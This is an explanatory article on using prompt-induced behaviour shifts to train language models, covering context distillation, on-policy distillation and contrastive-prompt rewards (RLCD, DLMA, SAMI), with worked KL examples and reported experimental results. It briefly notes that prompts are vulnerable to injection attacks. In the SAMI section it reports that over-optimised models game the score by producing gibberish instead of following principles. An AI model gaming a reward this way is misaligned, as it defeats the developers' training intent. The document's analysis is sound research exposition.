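# Prompt-Induced Behavior Shifts as a Training-Time Specification

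## How a prompt changes a model's behavior and how that change can define a training goal

A prompt-induced behavior shift is the difference between what a language model does with a given prompt and what it does without it. For example, if a developer puts an instruction to be honest before a conversation, the model will usually correct more of the user's false statements. The change lasts only as long as the instruction stays in the model's input. Several training methods use this temporary change to define the behavior the developer wants, and either make it permanent or use it to guide other training. The oldest, context distillation, dates from 2021 and trains a model without a prompt to match a model that has one.

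The intent is what the developer wants the trained model to do, including in cases the prompt doesn't cover. Nobody can measure intent directly, so these methods use the shift as a measurable proxy. How well they work depends on how closely the shift matches the intent.

### Models, prompts and training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Given a question, the model therefore has a probability distribution over all possible responses, and the reply a user reads is one sample from it. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's messages to set the model's role or rules. It changes this distribution over responses without changing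 the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Training changes the model's weights. The model first trains on very large amounts of text, then goes through post-training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a book-length introduction to post-training. Fine-tuning on examples raises the probability of responses the developer has collected as good answers. Preference training raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule gives each a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from a reference model.

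Any of these methods can update all the weights or only a low-rank adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product the developer adds to a frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

A prompt affects a model's response by changing its activations. These are lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer as intermediate results.

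### Measuring the shift

For any response to any question, the prompt-induced shift is a difference of two logarithms:

shift = log p(response | prompt, question) − log p(response | question)

The value is positive if the prompt made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same formula with an expert's worked demonstration in place of an instruction. They also note that a response's value is the sum of its tokens' values, so the same quantity can score a whole reply or any step within it. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) calls this quantity by its name in information theory, the pointwise mutual information between the context and the output.

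Suppose a user states something false, and the model has only three possible responses: agreeing, correcting the user, or lecturing the user about honesty. The developer then adds an honesty prompt.

| Response | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.600 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| Corrects | 0.399 | 0.88 | +0.79 |
| Lectures | 0.001 | 0.02 | +3.00 |

The prompt mostly works, raising corrections from 40% to 88% of responses. But the lecture has the largest log-ratio, even though the prompted model still produces it only 2% of the time. A log-ratio measures relative change, so a response that was extremely rare can have the largest increase and still be rare.

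Training often needs one number for the distance between the two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence supplies it by averaging the log-ratios, and the result depends on whose probabilities do the weighting. Weighting by the prompted probabilities gives the divergence of the prompted model relative to the unprompted one:

0.10 × (−1.79) + 0.88 × 0.79 + 0.02 × 3.00 ≈ 0.58 nats

(A nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce.) For the other direction, the signs flip and the unprompted probabilities do the weighting:

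0.600 × 1.79 + 0.399 × (−0.79) + 0.001 × (−3.00) ≈ 0.76 nats

Shenfeld and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.68 nats between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without a demonstration in its input. Ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations moved the model 1.26 nats from its starting point.

When a developer trains on a shift, the model with the prompt is the teacher, which supplies the training signal, and the model without it is the student. Forward KL weights differences between the two models by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights them by the student's. At the start of training the student is the unprompted model, so in the example forward KL is 0.58 and reverse KL is 0.76. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, forward KL penalizes the student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL penalizes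 the student for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, but puts little pressure on it to produce outputs it has so far left out.

The example confirms this. The largest term in the forward KL sum, 0.70, comes from the student correcting less often than the teacher, and the largest in the reverse KL sum, 1.08, comes from the student agreeing more often. The lecture adds 0.06 to forward KL and almost nothing to reverse KL. If the student never lectured, forward KL would be infinite because the teacher sometimes does, but reverse KL would stay finite.

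*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) notes that forward and reverse KL both reach their minimum when the student matches the teacher exactly. The choice between them therefore matters mainly when an exact match isn't possible. It is not settled which direction works better in practice. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from reverse KL but report that forward KL gave the best results.

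The prompt also changes the model's internal activations. A developer can measure this change by running the same response through the model with and without the prompt, then subtracting the unprompted activations from the prompted ones. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) did this for prompts that call for sycophancy (flattery and ready agreement), among other attributes. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, a variation that averaging over a whole response hides.

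There is also a mathematical reason to expect that a change to the weights can reproduce a prompt's effect. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that, within one transformer block (the repeating unit of these models), a small weight change can replace part of the context without changing the block's output. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to newer designs. On Google's Gemma 3, the altered model without the context generated the same tokens as the original model with it. However, the required change differs from token to token, so a permanent change that uses one set of weights for every token and question can only approximate the prompt's effect.

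### What developers do with a shift

The most direct use of a prompt-induced shift is as a training target. The student trains until its distribution without the prompt matches the teacher's distribution with it. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026), the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher sees the context. The training responses can come from the teacher or the student. Training on responses sampled from the student as it learns is called on-policy. Ye, Dong and colleagues favor this approach in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) because the student learns to correct its own mistakes.

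A developer can instead treat the log-ratio as a reward. The two uses are closer than they look. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed that minimizing reverse KL is a special case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With the unprompted model as the reference, their identity reads:

KL(student ‖ prompted) = KL(student ‖ unprompted) − average shift of the student's responses

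Matching the prompted model is therefore the same as maximizing the shift minus a penalty for diverging from the unprompted model, with both weighted equally. A student that always lectured would get the highest reward, 3.00, but its penalty would be 6.91, for a net score of −3.91. A student that copied the prompted distribution would have a reward and a penalty of 0.58 each, for a net score of zero, which is the best possible.

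That balance holds only when the reward and the penalty have equal weight. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows that when the reward counts λ times as much as the penalty, the optimal probability of each response is proportional to its prompted probability raised to the power λ, times its unprompted probability raised to the power 1 − λ. At λ = 2, the example's model agrees 0.7% of the time, corrects 82.3% and lectures 17.0%. At λ = 3, it corrects 34.8% of the time and lectures 65.1%, and with no penalty it always lectures.

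Yang and colleagues found that extra weight, with λ above 1, consistently improved results in mathematics and coding. But their teachers had become better at those tasks through reinforcement learning, so pushing further in the same direction had a good chance of helping. There is no similar assurance that amplifying a shift caused by a prompt's wording will help.

Scoring individual tokens also introduces a bias. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) examines teachers that have a verified solution in their input. It attributes a loss of reasoning ability in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters to the log-ratio used to score tokens, which gives the most credit to tokens that the solution already implies and too little to tokens in which the model deliberates. RLSD, a method discussed in *Rebellious Student* (2026), relies less on the ratio. It uses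 a separate check of the final answer to decide whether a response becomes more or less likely, and uses the ratio only to spread the credit among the response's tokens.

A developer can also average the activation difference over many responses to get a vector, then add that vector to the model's activations to produce the behavior without the prompt. Persona vectors, which represent character traits, are computed from averages of this kind. Finally, a developer can train a model to preserve a shift. For example, while training the model on an unrelated task, the developer can add a penalty for any change in how it responds to an honesty prompt.

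All of these uses start from a piece of text, which costs little to write. Yang, Klein and colleagues proposed *RLCD* (2023) because human preference labels are expensive and slow to collect at scale. They replaced the labels with prompts that ask for opposite behavior, using sixteen pairs of short phrases for harmlessness and one pair for helpfulness. Each task started from slightly more than 40,000 conversations. Prompts are also readable, so colleagues who will never inspect a reward model can dispute a prompt's wording. Its author can also try it on a few questions before paying for any training.

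The reasons for then training the prompt's effect into the weights are mostly practical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 406* distills a prompt of about 245 words that the model would otherwise process with every request. Heyman and Vandeputte add that prompts are vulnerable to injection attacks, in which other text in the input overrides the developer's instruction.

### Where the proxy can fail

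Shenfeld and colleagues base their method on the assumption that the shift a demonstration causes "reflects the expert's true intent". They say this requires the model with the demonstration to perform nearly as well as the best possible model and to stay close to the model it started from. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the base model solved 42% of cases and the model with demonstrations solved all of them. The researchers also read 50 of that model's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in each. These results are good evidence for the assumption in a favorable case, where the task has an answer key and each demonstration was an example response to the same request the model had to handle. A general instruction to be honest has neither advantage, and its effect can differ from the intent at three points.

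**A prompt may not express what its author means.** If an author wants false statements corrected but writes only that honesty matters, the lectures in the example may be a fair reading of the prompt. Wording can also cause unintended changes. Yang, Klein and colleagues advise making paired prompts as similar as possible on the surface, and in one of their illustrations the two differ only in the words "harmless" and "harmful". The responses should then differ in little besides the intended trait. A comparison between a prompt and no prompt lacks this control. A long, formal instruction may also make replies longer and more formal, and the log-ratio includes those changes along with the honesty.

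**The model may not follow the prompt.** The prompt in the Thinking Machines tutorial gives rules for labeling the language of a sentence, including one to check text in Arabic script for letters specific to Urdu. Given these rules, Qwen3.5-4B labeled ten of twelve sentences correctly, but it labeled an Urdu sentence as Arabic and a Turkish one as English. The student, with a rank-32 adapter trained on those twelve labels without the rules, then made errors in the same two languages on twelve new sentences.

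The teacher's mistake on the original Turkish sentence is easier to understand because that sentence contains none of the letters peculiar to Turkish. The new sentence has many of them, and the written rules would have determined its label, but the student had only the labels to learn from. Twelve sentences are too few for much of an experiment, but the mechanism is clear enough. Training on the shift copies what the prompted model did, including where it ignored its instructions.

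Training may not reproduce what the prompted model does. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) compute the average activation difference that an instruction causes and write it into the weights of a small Gemma 3 model, along with a matching change to its weight matrices. On adding and multiplying numbers, the altered model without the instruction matched the original model's prompted accuracy of 100%. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 92.7% on translating French words into English, and from 79.0% to 47.6% on naming a country's capital. The instructions were clear and the prompted model mostly followed them, so the loss arose in the transfer.

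A trained model can also outperform the prompted model it learned from. Ye and colleagues distilled a system prompt for safety classification into Llama-3.2-3B. The original model scored 30.7% without the prompt and 69.5% with it, while the trained student scored 83.1% without it. The extra accuracy is welcome, but it means the student's behavior differs from what its developer could inspect by prompting the original model. For a trait without an answer key, such as tact or honesty, developers could not use an accuracy score to tell whether such a difference was an improvement.

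## Context distillation, or training a model to act as if a prompt were present

Context distillation gives a prompt to a teacher model and trains a student model to respond the same way without it. The developer supplies the prompt and a set of questions but doesn't need example answers, because the training signal comes from the teacher.

### How the training works

In the off-policy form, the teacher writes the training responses. The developer puts the prompt before a question, samples the teacher's response, then removes the prompt and trains the student on the question and response alone. The simplest loss is cross-entropy, the same one that ordinary fine-tuning uses:

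cross-entropy loss = −average of log student(token) over the teacher's tokens

Here student(token) is the probability the student gives to a token after reading the question and the response so far. Yan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RoDeL*, use context distillation to store documents in a model's weights. They describe a common alternative, which compares whole next-token distributions with forward KL:

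off-policy loss = average of KL(teacher ‖ student) over the teacher's tokens

Averaged over many sampled responses, these losses differ only by the teacher's entropy (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are), which doesn't depend on the student. The cross-entropy loss is noisier because it uses only the token sampled from the teacher at each position.

In the on-policy form, the student writes a response without the prompt. The developer then runs the teacher over the prompt, the question and the student's response, and records the probabilities it gives to the next token at each position. The teacher generates no text. Ye and colleagues use reverse KL for this form:

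on-policy loss = average of KL(student ‖ teacher) over the student's tokens

Suppose a teacher with an honesty prompt almost never begins by agreeing with a false statement. Its responses then contain few examples of how to recover from such an opening, so a student trained only on them may begin with "You're right" and keep agreeing. In on-policy training, the student writes that opening itself, and the teacher assigns higher probability to a continuation that takes it back. This takes more compute because the student must keep generating new responses as it trains.

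Whether the student or the teacher writes the responses is a separate choice from the direction of the KL divergence. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), for example, uses student-written responses with forward KL. In OPSD, one model serves as both student and teacher, and the teacher is typically given a worked solution to the math problem the student is attempting. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews OPSD and its many later variants.

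The earlier example of a model that agrees, corrects or lectures shows how the direction of the KL divergence affects training. A training step adjusts the score behind each response's probability. Under forward KL, the adjustment is proportional to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which gives −0.500 for agreeing, +0.481 for correcting and +0.019 for lecturing. Under reverse KL, the adjustments are −0.621, +0.617 and +0.004. Reverse KL therefore lowers the score for agreeing, the common mistake, more than forward KL does, but raises the score for the rare lecture only a fifth as much.

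When the student doesn't match the teacher exactly, the direction of the KL divergence also affects how varied the student's responses are. Robert and Qader report that in a 2023 comparison on translation, summarization and arithmetic, reverse KL gave the best performance and the least diversity. They also describe a compromise that uses reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain. With reverse KL alone, 6.8% of the student's tokens had high entropy, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's.

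### Early versions

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced context distillation. The prompt it used contained 14 fictional conversations, totaling about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt took up much of the model's limited input.

Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have removed that drawback, but it would have had a different effect from prompting. The researchers gave the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its input, a model assigns a high probability to 64 coming next. Training on the list instead raises the probability the model assigns to such lists in general, but doesn't make its next text likely to begin with 64. To reproduce the prompt's effect, the researchers minimized the forward KL divergence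 between the original model with the prompt and a new model without it. They compared the models on text from a large general corpus, which neither model had generated.

On automated tests of toxic language, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. Human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which the researchers called weak evidence of some loss from distillation. The prompt also changed behavior in a way its writers wanted but hadn't written down. It improved results on a harmlessness test, even though none of its 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

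In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) applied the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Before distillation, an 11-billion-parameter student without instructions scored 9.0 across ten language tasks on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Distillation raised its score to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher, which was given the instructions.

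Another of their experiments shows that the choice of training questions matters. They assigned numbers to four classification tasks and trained a student to perform each task when it saw the matching number. They then shuffled the numbers among the tasks and distilled again. When each number appeared only with its own task's texts, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, because it was recognizing the task from the text and mostly ignoring the number. When they mixed the texts across tasks, the student scored 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one.

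The same thing could happen with an honesty prompt. If every training question contains a false statement, the student may learn to correct users whether or not they are wrong.

### On-Policy Context Distillation

On-Policy Context Distillation (Ye et al., February 2026) compared the on-policy method with the off-policy form. For medical questions and for classifying harmful content, the teacher received a system prompt produced by an automated search. For math, it received problem-solving notes that Qwen3-8B had extracted from its own earlier attempts, without checking them against correct answers. The researchers tried many sets of notes on validation problems and kept the best. In the results below, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student's starting model, and training lasted 50 steps of 128 questions each.

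| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt or notes | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
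| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The on-policy student did better than the off-policy one in six of the seven rows. Both did better than the prompted model in every row, which is unexpected because the method trains them to copy that model. Ye and colleagues suggest that the student benefited from training questions the original model had never seen. But the loss contains no correct answers, so those questions could help only through the teacher's responses to them. For math, the researchers also chose the checkpoint (a saved version of the student) with the highest test accuracy, which favors the students.

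A later experiment makes the student's advantage over its prompted teacher look less general. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the on-policy method on the same medical and safety data, with prompts optimized for each model. They averaged the last three checkpoints instead of picking the best. The student did better than the prompted model in only one of eight comparisons. Their prompted models were also more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.2% on the medical questions with its prompt, compared with 72.2% in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. So a weak prompt may explain some of the earlier gains over the teacher.

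On-policy training did less damage to other abilities. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a length limit. After distillation of the math notes, Qwen3-8B's IF-Eval score fell from 81.3% to 80.8% with on-policy training and to 80.4% with off-policy training. On a small navigation game, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 67.3% to 66.7% with on-policy training and to 65.4% with off-policy training. These differences are small, but when Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt into Qwen2.5-3B and tested it on medical questions, the on-policy student scored about four points higher than the off-policy one.

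The teacher also has to stay fixed, because if it keeps changing it is no longer the prompted model that the developer inspected. When Ye and colleagues let the teacher change along with the student, some runs became unstable, and medical accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B was 50.0%, compared with 56.8% with a frozen teacher.

The loss measures only the student's behavior without the prompt. Wang and colleagues put the prompt back after training and found that this lowered accuracy and overturned many correct answers in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Among the questions it had answered correctly without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong with the prompt.

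Their remedy is a forward KL penalty that keeps the student's responses with the prompt close to its responses without it. In the Llama case, accuracy with the prompt rose to 75.3%, and the share of overturned answers fell to 1.6%. The penalty reduced such harm in 12 of the 14 combinations. In one game where the student still needed the context, the penalty lowered its win rate with the context from 86.5% to 70.1%. All of these results come from one training run per setting.

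### What the student can copy

With a fixed prompt, the teacher's distribution depends only on the question and the response so far, and the student receives both. The student can therefore in principle match the teacher exactly, and Wang and colleagues note that the loss can reach zero. This is true whether the fixed prompt is a one-line instruction or a long constitution.

The teacher may instead see different information for each example, such as a worked solution or a document. If the student's input doesn't show which context the teacher saw, the student has to use one distribution for all the possible contexts. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove what this implies under forward KL in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*.

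The forward KL for one context is the cross-entropy between teacher and student minus the teacher's entropy. The student's log-probabilities are the same in every context, so the average cross-entropy depends only on the mean of the teacher's distributions. That cross-entropy equals the entropy of the mean plus the KL divergence from the mean to the student. Putting these together:

average KL(teacher ‖ student) = entropy(mean teacher) − average entropy(teacher) + KL(mean teacher ‖ student)

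Training the student changes only the last term, which is zero when the student equals the mean teacher. The remaining loss is the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden context, conditional on the information the student has. It measures how much the token reveals about the context. It is zero only if the context makes no difference to the teacher's prediction given that information.

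For example, a teacher might see one of two equally likely contexts and choose between two answers. In one context it gives the answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and in the other 0.1 and 0.9. The best student gives each answer the mean probability, 0.5. This makes it less certain than the teacher is in either context, with an entropy of 0.693 nats rather than 0.325. The difference, about 0.37 nats, is the loss that training cannot remove.

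Reverse KL has the same problem. The student that minimizes it takes the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities across contexts, rescaled to sum to one. In this example the student again assigns 0.5 and 0.5, with a remaining loss of 0.51 nats. The two directions of KL give different results when one context nearly rules out an answer. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.5 in one context and 0.001 in the other, the forward-KL student gives it 25% and the reverse-KL student about 3%.

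Even when the context varies, a student may be able to infer it from the input. Hossain and colleagues point out that each math problem in their data has one reference solution, so a capable enough student could work out some of the solution from the problem. Robert and Qader draw a similar lesson from a self-driving project in which one agent learned to drive from the exact layout of the road, and a second agent that had only a camera learned by imitating the first. This worked because the camera image contained the information the first agent had.

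### Problems in recent experiments and proposed remedies

Most of the evidence on hidden context comes from mathematics, where researchers show the teacher a solution. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) reports early gains followed by steady decline, and attributes this pattern to the student absorbing information it won't have later. *CEPO* (2026) reports that OPSD and a related method fell below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. Other researchers report gains from OPSD, but some choose each run's best checkpoint, which can hide a later decline.

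**Referring to something the student can't see.** In *GATES*, Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026) trained a student model to answer math questions that another model had written from documents the student couldn't see. The teacher had the documents and could cite them in its responses, so a student that copied those responses would cite a source it had never read. The researchers used keywords to remove teacher responses that explicitly mentioned the document.

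A keyword filter can't catch reasoning that depends on the document without mentioning it. The researchers sampled eight teacher responses per question, kept the question only if at least four gave the same answer, and trained only on the responses that gave that answer. The student's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 46% to 62% with this check and to 54% without it. That 8-point difference is only four questions, because the held-out set had 50, but the check also added 4.3 points to the average on four public math benchmarks. Most of the gain came from teacher-written responses, and giving more weight to the on-policy loss made the results worse, so on-policy training is not always the better choice.

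Other remedies change the teacher's context. Shenfeld and colleagues introduced each demonstration as an example of a response, and found that this wording was enough to stop the teacher from repeating the demonstration verbatim. *MASS* (2026) hides random passages of the reference solution and scores each student response using several of these partial versions.

The prompted model's outputs need filtering even when the prompt is fixed and the student can match the model exactly. If the prompted model sometimes writes "as my instructions require", a student that copies it exactly will write the same thing and refer to instructions that aren't there.

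Hossain and colleagues cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts at math problems partway and had the model finish them either with the solution in its input (the teacher) or without it (the student). On attempts that had originally failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The solution therefore matters most on failed attempts, where the student is least likely to reproduce what the teacher does. About 72% of the training responses never reached a correct answer.

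*DemoPSD* (2026) mentions one remedy, which uses the teacher's entropy to decide where to apply distillation. Hossain and colleagues instead choose which responses to train on. Their method, OASIS, samples eight responses to each problem, checks the final answers, and trains on the shortest correct one. Its teacher sees another of the student's attempts at the same problem, usually a failed one, instead of the solution. The student's average entropy was 0.49 after OASIS, compared with 0.70 after standard OPSD. This result fits the derivation but doesn't prove it, because both methods also cap each token's contribution to the loss, and the researchers show that the cap can push a token's score the wrong way.

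On three math competitions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.6% before training, 62.8% after OPSD and 65.8% after OASIS. But OASIS generates many more tokens. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it generated 43.5 million in 100 steps, compared with 2.76 million for OPSD. OASIS also needs answers that a program can check, and a trait such as tact can't be checked that way.

A teacher with the solution discourages deliberative words such as "wait" and "maybe", so a student can sound more certain even when its probabilities become less certain. Robert and Qader report relative losses of up to 17% in models that normally reason at length before answering.

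But the missing words may not be the cause. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher discouraged such words in both short answers and long reasoning. Training on the short answers improved the model, but training on the long reasoning with the same solutions made it worse. Weakening the loss on those words barely changed how often the student used them.

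**Copying style along with substance.** Hossain and colleagues also broke down the teacher-student difference that the loss measures in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Only 29.6% of it came from the solution's content. The template that put the teacher into its reasoning mode accounted for 55.0%, and the instructions and formatting around the solution accounted for 15.4%.

One remedy is to write feedback that follows the student's response. Robert and Qader describe a critique that repeats the student's correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones. Students whose teacher saw this critique scored 5.27 points higher than students whose teacher saw the reference solution. The reference solution differed from the student's response in approach and wording, so it pushed the student to change every token, including those in steps that were already correct.

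Another remedy is to show the teacher less. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced full solutions, which averaged 657 tokens, with hints of about 18 to 39 tokens that named a method, framed the problem or gave its category. The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter one, but the full solution was slightly better at 1.7 billion parameters. The full solution moved the teacher furthest from the student at every size, even where the best hint produced a better student, so a large prompt-induced shift is not a sign that a prompt will work well for training.

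Zhang and colleagues tested how much the solution contributed. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a teacher that received no solution but worked in reasoning mode, while the student answered directly. After 100 steps, accuracy had risen by 1.8 points. It rose by 1.7 points when the teacher received the answer to a different problem, and by 2.4 points when the teacher received a complete reasoning trace for the correct problem.

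A developer who distills a behavior prompt can run the same kind of test by training a second student with an irrelevant prompt of similar length and format. Contrastive self-distillation makes a related comparison during training by using a second prompt to cancel the effects that both prompts share.

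## Rewards computed from opposing prompts

With a pair of contrastive prompts, a developer asks a model for opposite behaviors, such as honesty and dishonesty, in otherwise similar words. In ordinary preference training, people read two responses and choose the better one. Contrastive prompts make this step unnecessary because the developer already knows which prompt should produce the better response.

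### Labeling responses by their prompts

Yang, Klein and colleagues introduced RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) in 2023. The model answers each question twice, once under the positive prompt and once under the negative one, and the developer labels the response given under the positive prompt as preferred without checking it. A preference model learns to predict these labels, and its score becomes the reward for training the original model without either prompt.

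The researchers give two rules for writing a pair of prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired trait, and the two should otherwise be as similar as possible. They suggest the second rule often deserves more attention, because training amplifies even a small difference in wording.

The main alternative at the time was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model writes two responses under the same prompt and then judges which is better. The two responses are often so similar that the judgment is mostly noise. With LLaMA-7B, RLAIF's preference model agreed with human labels on harmlessness 35.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while RLCD's was only slightly better than guessing at 52.4%. Even so, GPT-4 judged the final RLCD model more harmless than the RLAIF model in 84.8% of comparisons, and human raters agreed. Human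 raters saw almost no difference in harmlessness between RLCD and context distillation on the same positive prompts, but they clearly preferred RLCD for helpfulness.

RLCD's advantage came partly from small models being poor judges. In one variant, the model judged the RLCD pairs again and its labels replaced the original ones. When LLaMA-7B produced the data, GPT-4 favored the original labels for harmlessness in 86.0% of comparisons. With LLaMA-30B, the figure was 54.6%, and GPT-4 favored the new labels for story outlines. Current models are much better judges than either, so labeling by prompt has lost much of its appeal.

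Yang, Klein and colleagues also argued that the positive responses don't need to be good, only better than the negative ones on the trait. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It found that the quality of the preferred responses mattered most in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. RLCD uses a different training method, but a developer who combines its labels with DPO should still care how good the positive prompt's responses are.

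### Scoring responses by their probabilities

Labeling by prompt sometimes ranks the worse response higher. In the earlier example, the honesty prompt produces agreement 10% of the time, correction 88% and a lecture 2%. Suppose a dishonesty prompt produces them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. In about 1% of pairs, labeling will then rank an agreement above a correction. In another 17%, both responses will be the same kind.

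Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, use the two prompts a second time to catch such cases. Their method, DLMA, scores each response by how much more likely it is under the positive prompt:

score = log p(response | positive prompt, question) − log p(response | negative prompt, question)

This is the prompt-induced shift measured against the negative prompt instead of no prompt. In the example, a correction scores +2.28, a lecture +0.69 and an agreement −2.20.

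DLMA subtracts the score of the response to the negative prompt from the score of the response to the positive prompt. The larger the difference, the further apart DPO pushes the probabilities of the two responses. A negative difference indicates that the label may be wrong. DLMA limits the difference to between −40 and 40 so that a few extreme pairs don't dominate.

RLCD's preference model learns the same score indirectly. If two responses come one from each prompt and we don't know which is which, then by Bayes' rule the log-odds that the first came from the positive prompt equal its score minus the other's. The preference model is trained to predict these odds, so with enough data it would arrive at DLMA's score.

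On responses that Llama-2-7B had written itself, the sign of the score difference matched human preferences 79.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% when the same model was asked which response was better. But on an existing safety dataset, whose responses came from other sources, the sign matched human preferences 51.0% of the time, no better than chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that responses from other sources differ in many ways besides the trait, and that the score reflects those differences too.

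In comparisons on safety questions, GPT-4 preferred the DLMA model to an RLCD model 43% of the time, preferred the RLCD model 25% of the time, and judged the rest ties. Against the original model with the positive prompt, DLMA won 47% of comparisons and lost 18%. Liu and colleagues say that context distillation can, in theory, do no better than the prompted model, while their method can surpass it.

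### Contrasts across many constitutions

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, extend the contrast to more than two prompts. In their method, SAMI, a language model writes principles and their opposites, which the researchers combine into short constitutions. The model being trained answers each question once under each constitution. Training then raises the probability of each response under its own constitution relative to the others:

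score = log [p(response | own constitution) ÷ average p(response | each constitution)]

A second term compares different responses under the same constitution. The average includes the response's own constitution, so with two constitutions the score can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. DLMA's score has no upper limit until the researchers impose one.

Unlike RLCD and DLMA, SAMI aims to teach the model to follow whichever constitution it receives instead of adopting one permanently, so the constitution stays in the input during training and use. After three rounds of training Mistral-7B, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original on 66% of helpfulness questions and 77% of harmlessness questions. In a separate experiment with Llama-3-70B, the trained model also beat the original on principles it hadn't seen in training, with win rates of up to 67%.

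A model can raise SAMI's score by producing anything distinctive for each constitution, even if it doesn't follow the principles. Fränken and colleagues report that too much optimization produces "gibberish". A KL penalty didn't help in initial tests, but taking few training steps in the early rounds prevented the problem. A follow-up, *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), compared SAMI with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4 judged SAMI's responses closer to the given principles in 57.5% of comparisons.

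### When a reward reproduces the prompted model

As the first section explained, matching the prompted model is the same as maximizing the log-ratio reward with an equally weighted KL penalty. To see what happens at other weights, let b be the weight of the penalty relative to the reward (1/λ in the earlier notation). Training then maximizes:

average of log(prompted ÷ unprompted) − b × KL(student ‖ unprompted)

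Define a target distribution in which each response's probability is proportional to:

p(response | question) × [p(response | prompt, question) ÷ p(response | question)]^(1/b)

Taking the logarithm of this target and substituting it into the objective leaves a constant minus b × KL(student ‖ target). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the student equals the target, so the target is the optimum.

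At b = 1, the unprompted probabilities cancel, which leaves exactly the prompted model. Above 1, the optimum lies between the unprompted and prompted models. Below 1, it exaggerates the prompt's effect. The honesty prompt in the example gives these optimal distributions:

| Penalty weight b | Agrees | Corrects | Lectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 88.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 5.4% | 91.0% | 3.6% |
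| 0.5 | 0.7% | 82.3% | 17.0% |
| 0.25 | under 0.1% | 5.6% | 94.4% |

A little exaggeration helps here because it reduces agreements faster than it increases lectures. More exaggeration mostly increases lectures, since they have the largest ratio.

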